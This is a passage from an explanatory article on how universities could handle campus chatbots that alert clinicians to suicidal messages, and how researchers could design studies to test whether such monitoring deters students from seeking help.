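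The question lets a pupil who was writing a short story clear up the mistake before anyone at school hears about it. It also lets a frightened pupil say no, and 24 hours is a long time if the danger is real. Pupils should know beforehand that a clinician will read the chat even if they say no, because otherwise the question seems to offer a choice they don't have.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to Chatterjee that a trained person could join the conversation. She considers OpenAI's trusted contacts only a small step, partly because a user can avoid the feature by opening another account. A university could have the chatbot offer to bring in a counsellor, and let the student decide except in an emergency. The student would know who was reading and from what point, and earlier messages could stay private.

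### What a decisive study would measure

A university could start by repeating the 1997 experiment with a real chatbot. Researchers would recruit students who had recently felt low, randomly show each of them one of several notices about how their chats would be handled, and count how many mentioned suicidal thoughts in the conversation that followed. The researchers would have to handle each chat as its notice described. The experiment would take weeks and would measure what students typed instead of what they said they would do. But the volunteers would know they were in a study, and the most secretive students wouldn't volunteer.

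A larger trial would have to follow whole campuses. California State University could announce the same monitoring system at its campuses on randomly chosen dates, then compare campuses that had started with those that had not. The main outcome could be suicide attempts and hospital treatment for self-harm, because deaths are too rare. If 10 in every 100,000 students die by suicide each year, detecting a 26% reduction with the usual statistical standards would take about four million student-years of data. With 460,000 students, that is nearly nine years, and differences between campuses would make it longer.

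Counting flags would not be enough either, because the number could fall if students felt better or if they stopped confiding. The most useful measure would be an anonymous survey, run by outside researchers, that asked students whether they had thought about suicide and whom they had told: a friend, a counsellor, the campus chatbot, another chatbot or nobody. If monitoring deters people from seeking help, the share who told nobody should rise after the announcement. If Reiley is right about spillover, more students should tell a person.

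The researchers would also need to find out how many of the flagged students were already known to campus staff, since flagging someone who already sees a counsellor adds little. They would have to ask students who were flagged by mistake whether they would still use the chatbot or the counselling centre. They should report results separately for LGBTQ+ students and others who have more to fear from exposure, because an average benefit could hide harm to these students.
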